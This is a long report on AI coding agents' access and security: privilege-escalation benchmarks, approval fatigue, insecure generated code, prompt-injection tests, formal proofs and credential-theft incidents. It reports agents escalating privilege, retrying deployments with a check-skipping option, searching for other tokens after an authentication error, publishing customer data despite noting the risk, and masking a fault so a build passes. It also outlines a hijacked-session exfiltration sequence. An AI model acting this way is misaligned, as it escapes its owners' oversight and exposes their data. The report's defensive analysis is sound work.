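The table shows how often each of the eleven models used more privilege than it needed. The first column combines the rates for all five types of risk in the test. The other two columns show the rates for authority escalation (using administrator rights where ordinary ones would do) and scope expansion (affecting more users or systems than the task involves).

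| Model | All scenarios | Authority escalation | Scope expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 42.4% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 6.1% |
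| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 2.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 3.6% | 1.0% |

Six models exceeded 30%, and three stayed below 10%. Every model escalated its authority more often than it expanded its scope. If the same holds for the developer's agent, the agent is more likely to override the review rule on the repository it is fixing than to change the other 49 repositories.

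Failures of lower-privilege tools caused much of the escalation. GPT-5.2 used too much privilege in 53 scenarios. It chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 of them, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Fewer runs remained at each stage, so the chance of escalating must have risen faster than these counts. Checking only the agent's first choice would miss 48 of the 53 cases.

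These rates probably don't carry over directly to real work. Real tools differ in what they can do, and an agent with an unreliable tool may have good reason to try a stronger one. The test's instructions also told the agents they could try other tools after a failure, which some may have taken as permission. Newer models have already replaced several of those tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

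Similar things also happen outside simulations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee who asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control over the cloud account, and an automatic check stopped it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that, after its deployment failed a safety check, tried again with an option that skips the check. These are two incidents from one company's records, so they can't show how common the behaviour is in newer models.

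### Training agents to prefer less privilege

Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to reduce over-privileged tool use much. Yang and colleagues applied AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, to two small models. Ministral 8B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use only fell from 68.8% to 62.5%. For Qwen2.5 7B, harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes some sense, because a task like enrolling a student isn't harmful, and the agent has to learn to prefer one legitimate way of doing it over another.

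When the agent was told to prefer tools with minimal privileges and to retry before escalating, it made fewer over-privileged choices, but the effect weakened as the failures continued.

Training on the choice itself worked better. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned models on 1,994 examples that compared the tools' privileges and kept to the lower ones after an error. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a score for each attempt:

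- 1 for finishing the task with only lower-privilege tools
- 0.3 for trying all of those tools first but not finishing with them
- −1 for using a higher-privilege tool too early
- 0.1 for anything else

A small adjustment also discouraged long responses. After this training, Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and a smaller Qwen model that reasons before it answers reached 18.9%. The models kept almost all their general ability, and the largest loss was about four percent of one model's score on a tool-selection test.

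The training and test tasks were different, but in both, the lower-privilege tools failed once and then worked. Some of the improvement may come from learning to retry, which would help less when a tool is down for an hour. Even after training, Qwen3-8B used too much privilege nearly three times as often as GPT-5.2 did without this training.

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a further experiment on ToolPrivBench that would compare agents given no guidance, an instruction to use less privilege, visible prices for each permission, or visible prices with an enforced budget, as in elastic least privilege. If prices alone worked, they would be easy to add to existing tools. If only the enforced budget worked, the developer would be better off limiting the token. Until someone runs this experiment, training and prompting are best treated as ways to reduce how often an agent misuses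 a broad token, since neither changes what the token allows.

### People approving more access

An agent with narrow permissions has to ask for more, and the person answering may stop reading the requests. The usual evidence is that people accept 93% of a coding agent's permission prompts. That figure comes from Anthropic's March 2026 post about building auto mode, a Claude Code feature that replaces most permission prompts with an automatic check. Anthropic didn't say how many users or prompts it counted. In August it gave a figure of 97%.

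A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that the approvals were wrong, because most of a coding agent's requests are routine, such as running tests or listing files. If 1 request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests and one who reads nothing approves 100%. To judge how well people review requests, we need to know how many of the dangerous ones they approve.

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid software testers would reject a dangerous command. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

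This is much stronger evidence of approval fatigue than the 93% figure. It may still exaggerate the problem, because the testers worked in an environment made for the study and had no projects of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. But even if people are three times as careful with their own code, they would still miss more than half of such commands.

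People also grant agents permanent permissions. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. A developer who approves commands one at a time can change their mind later, but a rule written in a moment of impatience stays in effect.

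Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those plans were probably poor, so the difference can't show that people are better at finding security risks in plans. But it does suggest that people read a plan before deciding, which supports Jarmak's advice to ask for approval of whole operations.

An automatic reviewer avoids fatigue but still makes mistakes. In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real agent actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Auto mode let 17% of them through, while blocking only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic advises against using auto mode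 in place of careful human review for important infrastructure.

Anthropic later compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their work could explain part of the gap. For the developer, an automatic reviewer is probably better than a tired human, but neither reduces the access that the token grants.

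### The cost of too little access

People have good reason to grant broad access, because narrow permissions stop legitimate work. In early 2021, GitHub restricted workflows started by Dependabot, its tool for updating a project's libraries, because a compromised library could otherwise have stolen the project's secrets (GitHub, 2021). The affected workflows got a read-only token and no secrets, and GitHub warned that any that tried to write to the repository would fail. An agent with a read-only token would fail at the build fix for the same reason.

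A restriction can even lead people to do something less safe. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from workflows that outsiders start from their own copies of its code. Some projects use Chromatic, a tool for reviewing visual designs, and want it to work for outside contributors too. Koishybayev and colleagues found that the available setting would have released all of a project's secrets to those workflows. Some maintainers instead put Chromatic's token in a public file, which was reasonable given their options because it exposed only one secret. A setting that released only the Chromatic token to those workflows would have made publishing it unnecessary.

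An agent with too little access may also finish the task badly. Suppose the failing build comes from a change in a shared library that the agent can't read. The agent may notice the problem and ask for access, or it may see only an error in its own repository and add code that hides the symptom. The build then passes, the developer merges the agent's code, and the fault remains in the library. The agent has stayed within its permissions, but the developer would have been better off if the agent could also have read the library's repository.

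Some agents respond to a refusal by looking for a way around it. Anthropic reports that one agent got an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens without asking the user. ToolPrivBench doesn't measure how often this happens, because its errors were deliberately unrelated to permissions. But if an agent treats a refusal like any other failure, a narrow token could lead it to look for a broader one. The developer therefore also has to remove other credentials from the agent's environment when narrowing the token.

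Narrow access also takes more of people's time. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that a developer can't start a large task and walk away if the agent asks about every command. Some developers respond by turning the checks off, which leaves them with less protection than a moderately broad grant of access would have given them.

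How much these limits hinder an agent depends on how they work, since Progent barely reduced the number of tasks its agents completed and IsolateGPT reduced it much more. For the developer, read access to a few related repositories may be worth the extra exposure if their code isn't sensitive, because it helps the agent find the real cause of a fault. Write access to them is harder to justify until the agent has found something there to change.

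### What surveys can show

Security vendors often survey their potential customers about AI agents. The most relevant result comes from Teleport (2026), which sells identity and access management systems. In December 2025, a research firm interviewed 205 senior security and infrastructure leaders on its behalf. Of the organisations whose AI systems had too many privileges, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that gave AI only the access it needed. Teleport concludes that access, not AI, makes these systems unsafe.

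The difference is large, but the measurements are loose. The survey counted incidents that respondents strongly suspected as well as those they had experienced. Its definition of AI in infrastructure covered everything from autonomous agents to compliance automation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. The comparison group may also have been small. Across all respondents, 59% reported an incident. If every organisation belonged to one of the two groups, that rate implies that only about 60 were in the comparison group, and about 10 of those had an incident.

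Even with better measurements, the correlation wouldn't show that broad permissions caused the incidents. An organisation that uses AI for more kinds of work will probably grant it more access and also have more chances for something to go wrong. The cause could also run the other way, because a security leader who has just dealt with an incident is more likely to decide that the AI had too much access. Organisations that manage permissions carefully may also train their staff better and update their software sooner, and any of those habits could reduce incidents.

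Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) also found that 72% of organisations that were confident in their AI deployments reported incidents, compared with 33% of the others. Confidence might make people careless, but it seems at least as likely that confident organisations use more AI. Heavier AI use could also explain part of the difference in incident rates between organisations with broad and narrow permissions.

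In October 2026, Zorz reported on a larger survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Most agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat, yet only a quarter named explicit permissions as one of their two main controls. The survey is useful evidence of what companies say they do, but it can't establish how much harm results, especially since its count of security issues includes warning signs.

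A better study would randomly assign broad or narrow access to similar teams using the same agent for the same work, and count incidents the same way in both groups. The tests of Progent and similar systems come closer to this than the surveys do, because they run the same attacks with and without permission limits. They can show that narrow permissions stop planted attacks, but not how many of the incidents companies report would have happened even with narrow permissions.

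## Unsafe code written within permitted actions

An agent can respect every limit the developer sets and still leave a serious flaw in the website. It has to change code to fix the build, and permission to change code covers bad changes as well as good ones. The agent's token and sandbox don't restrict what its code does later, when other programs run it with their own access.

### From an edit to a running website

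Suppose the failing build belongs to the repository behind the developer's live website. The agent's token covers only that repository, and the agent can push to a branch but can't merge. Its change would typically go through these stages:

| Stage | Whose authority the code runs with | What the code may reach | Decision needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tests its edit | The agent's, inside the sandbox | One repository and a few network destinations | None |
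| GitHub builds the branch | The build workflow's | The workflow's token and any secrets the build receives | Usually none |
| The developer tries the branch on a laptop | The developer's | Personal files, saved logins and all 50 repositories | The developer's choice to run it |
| A release workflow deploys the merged code | The release workflow's | Deployment keys and the live website | The review before merging |
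| Visitors use the website | The website's own account | The customer database and the payment service | None |

GitHub usually builds the branch before anyone has read the code, and that build is the first time the code runs with more authority than the agent had. The same risk on a reviewer's laptop is easy to overlook. A careful reviewer may download the branch and run its tests to check the fix, and those tests run with the reviewer's own permissions, outside the agent's sandbox.

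The difference in authority between the agent and the code it writes is often largest once the website is live. The agent never had access to customer records, but the website needs that access to work. A missing check in the agent's code could therefore let a stranger read records that the agent could not.

OpenAI advises that a coding agent able to propose a change shouldn't automatically be able to deploy it. If every merge triggers a deployment, as it does for this website, an agent with permission to merge can also deploy.

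### Build scripts, tests and configuration files

Build scripts and tests run as soon as the agent pushes its branch, while an ordinary page of the website runs only after somebody has merged and deployed it. Build scripts and tests therefore matter most if the build can access secrets. Configuration files can matter as much, because they determine which programs the build runs, where it downloads libraries from, and which checks a change must pass. A one-line change to the list of library versions can bring in thousands of lines of code that nobody on the project wrote.

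GitHub requires a separate permission to edit the workflow files that define a build. This gives only limited protection, because a workflow often just runs the project's tests, which an agent fixing a build usually needs to edit.

Running tests is risky for the agent too. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) measures how coding agents behave in repositories that contain planted attacks. When the user asked for a test run, agents completed the task 68.7% of the time, but the attack also succeeded in about half of those completed runs. Agents completed the task without the attack succeeding in only 34.9% of runs, and no other type of request had a lower rate.

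The developer can reduce the risk by giving branch builds a read-only token and no valuable secrets. The deployment key can stay in a separate release workflow that runs only on merged code. Some tests need a credential, for example to contact a payment service, but a test account with no real money in it is usually enough.

### Why access control can't judge code

Access control determines whether an identity may perform an operation on a resource. In the build fix, GitHub checks whether the agent's token may write to the branch. The result is the same whether the agent adds a correct password check or one that accepts any password.

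A finer policy could deny the agent access to release scripts, which is worth doing because a file's role often determines which identity runs it. But someone must be allowed to write the login code, and no rule about who may write it can ensure that it is safe.

Another program could read the code and check whether it is safe, but Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how well this can work. If a property depends on what a program computes rather than how its text is written, and some programs have the property while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

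The proof uses the same argument as the earlier results on access rights and agents. A script could run any chosen program and then leak the customer database, so a perfect leak checker would also reveal whether that program stops.

The theorem rules out only a checker that always gives an answer, is always right, and works on every program. A useful checker can give up one of these three properties. It might approve only code that it can prove safe and reject the rest, including some safe code. The developer also needs an answer about only one website, and people can prove properties of particular programs. A firewall can block a leak that no checker predicted.

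For ordinary code, defining "safe" is a more common difficulty. A page that displays a customer's address may be correct or a serious leak, depending on who views it. If the developer never told the agent who should see the address, a checker that reads only the code may be unable to determine whether the page is safe.

### Accidental flaws

Flaws in generated code are an old problem. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) cites an early study by Pearce and colleagues, who found that roughly 40% of completions from the coding assistant Copilot were vulnerable in situations where security mattered. That study tested short pieces of code, while newer benchmarks require working software and test it with attacks.

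BaxBench is a 2025 benchmark in which models build the server side of web applications. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) cites published results in which Claude Opus 4.5's applications were both correct and secure 56% of the time, rising to 69% when the model was reminded of the specific weaknesses to avoid. A rerun for the paper produced 61% and 82%, but it had only 28 pairs of results, too few to measure the reminder's effect reliably.

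The same paper gave a model detailed security requirements, and some of the resulting code failed the functional tests because it was too strict. For example, one application required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used a shorter one. A low functional score can therefore result partly from code that a security-minded developer would prefer.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) present a newer and harder test in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They turned each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks, in which the agent fills in missing functions, writes whole files, or rebuilds a larger part of the repository. The largest tasks removed about 4,100 lines of code on average. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

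Across six agents, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the 450 tasks produced working code. Claude Fable 5 had the best rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1%. The researchers reran four of the other models with one added sentence asking for secure code:

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Working and secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
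| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The reminder takes almost no effort to add and barely affected whether the code worked, so the developer should probably include one. Even with the reminder, most tasks ended without secure code.

In one task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports uploaded archives. It fixed a bug with corrupt archives and passed all 14 functional tests, but it failed all four security tests because it read the uploaded files with a library's unsafe default setting. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol chose the safe setting. Kimi-K3 had tested its work thoroughly, writing 33 checks of its own, but only for the behavior the instructions described.

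Success varied widely by type of weakness. Agents produced working and secure code in 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, where the defence is often a local check, such as making sure that data fits in the space reserved for it. The rate was 18.3% for access control, 2.4% for server-side request forgery, which lets an outsider make the server send requests to addresses they choose, and 0.7% for information exposure, where the program reveals data it should withhold. To avoid the last two, an agent has to know which addresses to refuse or which data to withhold, and the instructions didn't specify either.

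These results don't mean that three-quarters of an agent's everyday changes are dangerous, because Wu and colleagues chose places where a serious flaw had already occurred and, for the public vulnerabilities, favoured the hardest cases. They also didn't test human programmers on the same tasks. Some agents reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw, which might happen less often with private code. But each task tested for only one known weakness, so code that passed could still have contained others.

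Agents wrote code that both worked and was secure at least as often when they rebuilt part of a repository as when they did the smaller task of filling in a function. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function may lead an agent to recreate the original flaw. If so, a small fix in an old repository deserves as much scrutiny as a new feature.

### Flaws that an attacker plants

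An accidental flaw does no harm until it causes a failure or someone finds it. An attacker who plants a flaw through prompt injection already knows where it is and may have designed it to get past the project's tests. Assessing the risk from each kind of flaw requires different evidence, because a benchmark with no attacker doesn't measure how often an agent will follow planted instructions.

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 212 risky software tasks. Some tasks put the dangerous request in the user's instructions, while others hid it in files, search results or command output. The harms included adding an unsafe library, publishing unsafe code and weakening a security check, as well as harms outside the code, such as deleting data. Programs checked whether the harm had occurred.

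Each task had a harmless twin, so that an agent couldn't score well just by being unable to do the work. The researchers ran every task and every twin four times. They scored only the tasks whose twin the agent completed all four times, and they counted a task as harmful if any of its four risky runs caused harm. They tried 11 models in five harnesses, including these combinations:

| Model and harness | Tasks with harm in any of four runs | Harmless twins completed all four times |
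|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max in Pi | 18.7% | 95.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 20.9% | 92.0% |
| GLM-5.3 in Mini-SWE-agent | 28.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex | 63.6% | 97.2% |
| GLM-5.3 in Codex | 77.0% | 96.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8's harm rate of 20.9% across four runs means its average rate for a single run was between about 5% and 21%. The researchers turned off permission checks in Claude Code, and both approvals and the built-in sandbox in Codex, so the figures don't show how the products perform with those protections. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models.

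The two GLM-5.3 results are striking because the same model completed the same share of harmless twins in both. Feng and colleagues think that a harness's instructions can make an agent less likely to stop. In one Codex run, the user asked Kimi-K3 to let anyone download a company's internal support files. In its written reasoning, the model noted that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then cited the instruction to work autonomously, made the change and published it.

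All of the 11 models except Claude Opus 4.8 caused harm more often when the danger was in the surrounding material than when it was in the user's request. Unsafe libraries were the hardest risk to avoid. In one case, Opus 4.8 restored an old version of a library and confirmed that it worked, but never checked whether it met the project's security requirements.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) describes a successful attack of this kind on a commercial product, an assistant that fixes GitHub issues. In a 2025 test, someone who could only view the code and open issues got the assistant to propose a harmful change. Its development team had assumed that a user who assigned it an issue was consenting to everything it then did. The researchers concluded that user approval wasn't a reliable boundary, because the person approving might not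 notice the planted instructions. The test covered one product using the open models of its time, so it can't show how often such an attack would work now.

### Review and scanning before release

Access control can ensure that code is reviewed, although it can't do the review itself. On a protected branch, GitHub can block any change that lacks an approval or fails a required test. The developer should set approvals to expire when new code is pushed, since otherwise the agent could add something after the review. The agent must also be unable to approve its own work or turn off the branch protection.

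V3AST-Bench includes a test of this boundary in which a user asks the agent to merge a change that has failed a required check. The agent isn't allowed to repair the change or alter the rules, so the only safe action is to stop. With a properly protected branch, the developer wouldn't have to rely on the agent stopping.

The reviewer can be a person, another model or both. A second model might help because different models make different mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' test of six agents, the best single agent produced working and secure code on 25.1% of tasks, while at least one of the six did so on 44%. Reaching 44% would require knowing which of the six versions was secure, and no agent succeeded on the remaining 56%. The test measured how well agents write code, and reviewing it may be easier because a reviewer looks for flaws from the start.

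Automatic scanning has improved a great deal. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model flagged 6,202 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects that the model rated as high or critical severity. Human experts, mostly from independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical. These figures measure how often a warning is right but not how many flaws the model missed, which a developer needs to know before relying on a clean scan.

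Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) describes the search for flaws as easy to run in parallel, and confirming, prioritising and repairing them as the bottleneck now. A developer with 50 repositories could easily get more warnings than they have time to handle.

### Limiting harm after release

A staged release sends new code to a small share of visitors first, so the developer can return everyone to the old version if errors rise. This works well for a flaw that crashes pages, but much less well for one that shows private records to anyone who changes a number in a web address, because the site appears to work normally until somebody tries it.

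Saltzer and Schroeder's principle covers every program, so it applies to both the website and the agent that writes it. The website's account might be able to read the product list and add orders, but not delete customers. A firewall might let the website contact only the payment service, so an attacker who finds a request forgery flaw can't use it to reach the developer's other servers. This is especially useful because agents rarely avoid that flaw when they write the code.

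The remaining harm comes from access that the website needs. If it has to show customers their own orders, its database account can usually read everyone's orders, and a missing check could reveal them all. Some databases can restrict each request to one customer's rows, but someone has to set that up correctly. The settings should also be outside the agent's control, because otherwise a single change could both add a flaw and widen the website's access.

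### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification can cover every possible input to a program, including those that testing misses. Someone states precisely what the program must do, a person or a model writes a mathematical proof that it does, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

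Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. It started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would finish normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 MB. Claude also fixed bugs it found along the way.

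This is a major advance, because no amount of fuzz testing could try every such input. It also shows that Rice's theorem doesn't prevent useful proofs about real programs. But the guarantee has limits:

- It covers the ways in which the 239 test programs use the libraries. Another program might call the same library differently.
- It assumes a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor.
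- It doesn't establish that the libraries give correct answers. One that reads every date as the wrong year could still finish normally.

Most websites run on other processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a whole Linux process on the much more common 64-bit x86 design.

Even with a wider choice of processors, someone still has to decide what to prove. The proofs are strongest on memory errors, the type of weakness that agents already avoided most often in Wu and colleagues' test. But a website can show one customer's orders to another, or send a request to a forbidden address, without crashing. To prove that a website keeps orders private, someone would first have to write down who may see which order.

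Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this is now the bottleneck, since a checked proof covers only the stated requirements and the chosen model of the system. Their company sells verification services, but the point follows from what a proof is. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that people have to trust the model of the machine and the proof checker. He notes that bugs were found even in well-known verified systems that experts had reviewed closely, and wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "verified".

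An agent can write more proofs than anyone could read, as *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) illustrates, but a sound checker makes reading them unnecessary. The developer still needs to read the requirements, especially if an agent wrote them, because a hijacked agent could write a correct proof of a requirement too weak to matter.

### Two serious flaws a month

An invented example shows how the safeguards fit together. Suppose the developer's agents make 200 changes a month, 5% of the changes contain a serious accidental flaw, and the checks before release catch 80% of those. The number of flawed changes that reach production each month is

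`200 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 2`

If the flaws occur independently, at least one gets through in about 87% of months. They also accumulate, so if each flaw stays in production for six months before someone fixes it, about 12 are live at any time. Scanning the live code and fixing flaws within one month would reduce that to two, although two new ones would still reach production every month.

Each row below changes one thing about the example:

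| Change | Flaws reaching production per month | Harm from each flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A security reminder cuts flawed changes from 5% to 4% | 1.6 | Same |
| A second, independent check catches half of what the first checks miss | 1 | Same |
| One change in ten skips the checks | 2.8 | Same |
| Proofs rule out three of the ten original flaws | 1.4 | Same |
| New code goes to 5% of visitors first | 2 | Lower, if someone notices the flaw in time |
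| The website can reach only the data and addresses it needs | 2 | Lower |
| The agent gets a narrower token that still allows all 200 changes | 2 | Same |

Protected branches help by preventing the third case. How much a second check helps depends on how independent it is of the first, because two reviewers who both overlook request forgery are little better than one. The figure for proofs assumes that existing checks would have missed 20% of the flaws the proofs rule out. If testing already caught all of those flaws, adding proofs would leave the total at two.

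Narrowing an agent's token does nothing to prevent accidental flaws in code the agent is supposed to write, but it still limits the other harm that a mistake or hijacking could do.

The calculation doesn't work for planted flaws, because an attacker can choose a type that the checks usually miss and can keep trying. Even if the checks caught 80% of planted flaws, an attacker who got the agent to write ten different flaws would have about an 89% chance of getting at least one into production.

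## When the owner's credentials are stolen

An attacker who steals the developer's login can tell the agent directly to put bad code on the developer's website, rather than planting an instruction and hoping the agent follows it.

The thief may not need the password. After a person signs in, most websites give the browser a session token that identifies that person for hours or weeks. Anyone who copies the token can usually act as that person until the session ends. Malicious software on the developer's computer can copy the token, or use the open session from that computer.

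### What a thief can do with the owner's session

Suppose the developer uses a hosted coding service whose agent holds a token for one repository. A thief with the developer's session on that service could take the private code like this:

1. The thief asks the agent to copy every private repository to a "backup server".
2. The agent finds that its token covers only one repository and requests access to the rest.
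3. The request appears in the thief's browser, and the thief approves it. The thief also adds the server to the list of permitted destinations.
4. GitHub checks the agent's new token, finds it valid and returns the code.

Every check passes, because each one depends on the owner's approval and the thief can supply it. The logs show the developer's name throughout.

Defences against prompt injection don't help much when the owner's credentials are stolen. They try to stop strangers' text from carrying the owner's authority, but the thief's text arrives through the owner's account. The agent isn't a confused deputy either, since it is working for the person the system recognises as its owner.

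The blast radius is now whatever the stolen session can grant, which may be far more than the agent currently holds. It depends on which session the thief has:

- If GitHub lets the coding service reach only one repository, a thief with only the coding service's session can't add the other 49. That would take the developer's GitHub login.
- If the developer authorised the service for all 50 repositories and narrowed the agent's token inside the service, the thief can undo the narrowing.
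- A thief with the developer's GitHub session can reach all 50 repositories directly, and may be able to delete them or switch off the review rule that protects the website.

In the last case, the thief doesn't need the agent but may still find it useful. The agent can search 50 repositories for forgotten passwords faster than a person could, and it may have access to other services that the thief can't sign in to.

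A backup in a separate account survives if the thief can't get into that account. The separation doesn't help if the thief can reset the backup account's password through the developer's email.

### When the thief takes the agent's token instead

A thief can also steal a token from the agent or its operator and use it to reach the owner's data without impersonating the owner. The agent's limits still apply in that case.

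| | Stolen agent token | Stolen owner session |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief can reach | What the token allows | Everything the owner can use or grant from that session |
| Effect of narrowing the agent's permissions | Limits the theft | Little, because the thief can widen them again |
| What ends the thief's access | The token expires or someone revokes it | Someone ends the session and removes any access the thief created with it |

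Drift, a chatbot agent that companies put on their websites, used OAuth tokens to connect to customer records in Salesforce. Google's threat intelligence team reported that between 8 and 18 August 2025 an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Google put the number of potentially affected organisations at more than 700. Salesloft, the company behind Drift, later reported that the attacker had access to its GitHub account between March and June, and then took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment.

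On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active Drift tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Revoking the tokens couldn't cancel any cloud keys in the exported records, so customers had to find and replace those keys themselves. Google later advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised, including those for services other than Salesforce.

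The attacker didn't have to trick the chatbot or sign in as a customer. Each customer's exposure depended largely on what it had let Drift read, so tighter permissions would have reduced the harm.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, but North Korea's government denies this. Binance published its preliminary findings on 3 November and hired outside experts to review them.

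*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an attack that involved three engineers. In June, Engineer A, who worked on the wallet systems, clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded Engineer B to download a coding assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that the computer's security software missed.

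On 20 October, the attackers used Engineer B's computer to get into one of Binance's internal AI tools, and through it they compromised the computers of Engineer A and a third engineer, C. On A's computer they found a token with permission to deploy containers. Nine days later they logged on to C's computer, used A's credentials to deploy a container, and ran a malicious script. According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), this let them reach the service that signs Binance's transactions. They then took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets in four minutes.

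The developer's case is different. The attackers at Binance used an engineer's deployment token, and neither Muncaster nor Radar Digital describes them posing as the AI tool's owner to approve its requests or change its policy. Neither explains what the tool normally did or how the attackers used it to reach other engineers' computers. It may have been an agent that followed the attackers' instructions, or just have had a connection to those computers that the attackers could use.

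Commentators disagree about how much the AI mattered. The title of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) attributes the hack to vibe coding, which means letting an AI write code with little checking. The evidence for this seems thin. Radar Digital reports that Engineer A was trying to set up an AI coding assistant when the tampered Homebrew got onto the computer, but Binance replaced that computer, and the break-in that led to the wallets began with Engineer B's fake interview.

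Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, however, considers the use of the victim's own AI tool the only new element in the hack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). The other steps involved a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and he says "none of it required a model".

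Segal's account fits the published sequence better. The AI tool helped the attackers reach two more computers, but A's token let them deploy the code that reached the wallets. Blocking either step might have stopped this attack, although attackers who had prepared for months might have found another way between the computers. Binance has since rebuilt the wallet system, the AI tool, and the tool's access controls.

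### Tests of hijacked agents

Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, sort the ways an agent can harm its own owner into eight categories. Two of them bear on stolen credentials:

- In a credential leak, the agent gives away passwords, keys or session tokens that belong to its owner or that others have entrusted to the owner. In 2024, researchers showed that planted text could make Slack's AI assistant reveal private tokens.
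- In hijacking, an attacker gains lasting control of the agent, for example by planting a false entry in its memory, and uses it with the owner's identity, credentials or access.

If the agent leaks the developer's session token, whoever receives it can take over as the agent's owner.

Zhang and Jiang tested a safety system called Nous, which checks an agent's actions with fixed rules and a language model. Another program, the verifier, looks for suspicious files and sequences of tool calls. On their own benchmark, Nous caught all 28 credential leaks. It caught 26 of 60 hijackings without the verifier and 56 with it, and raised no false alarms on 30 harmless cases of the same type.

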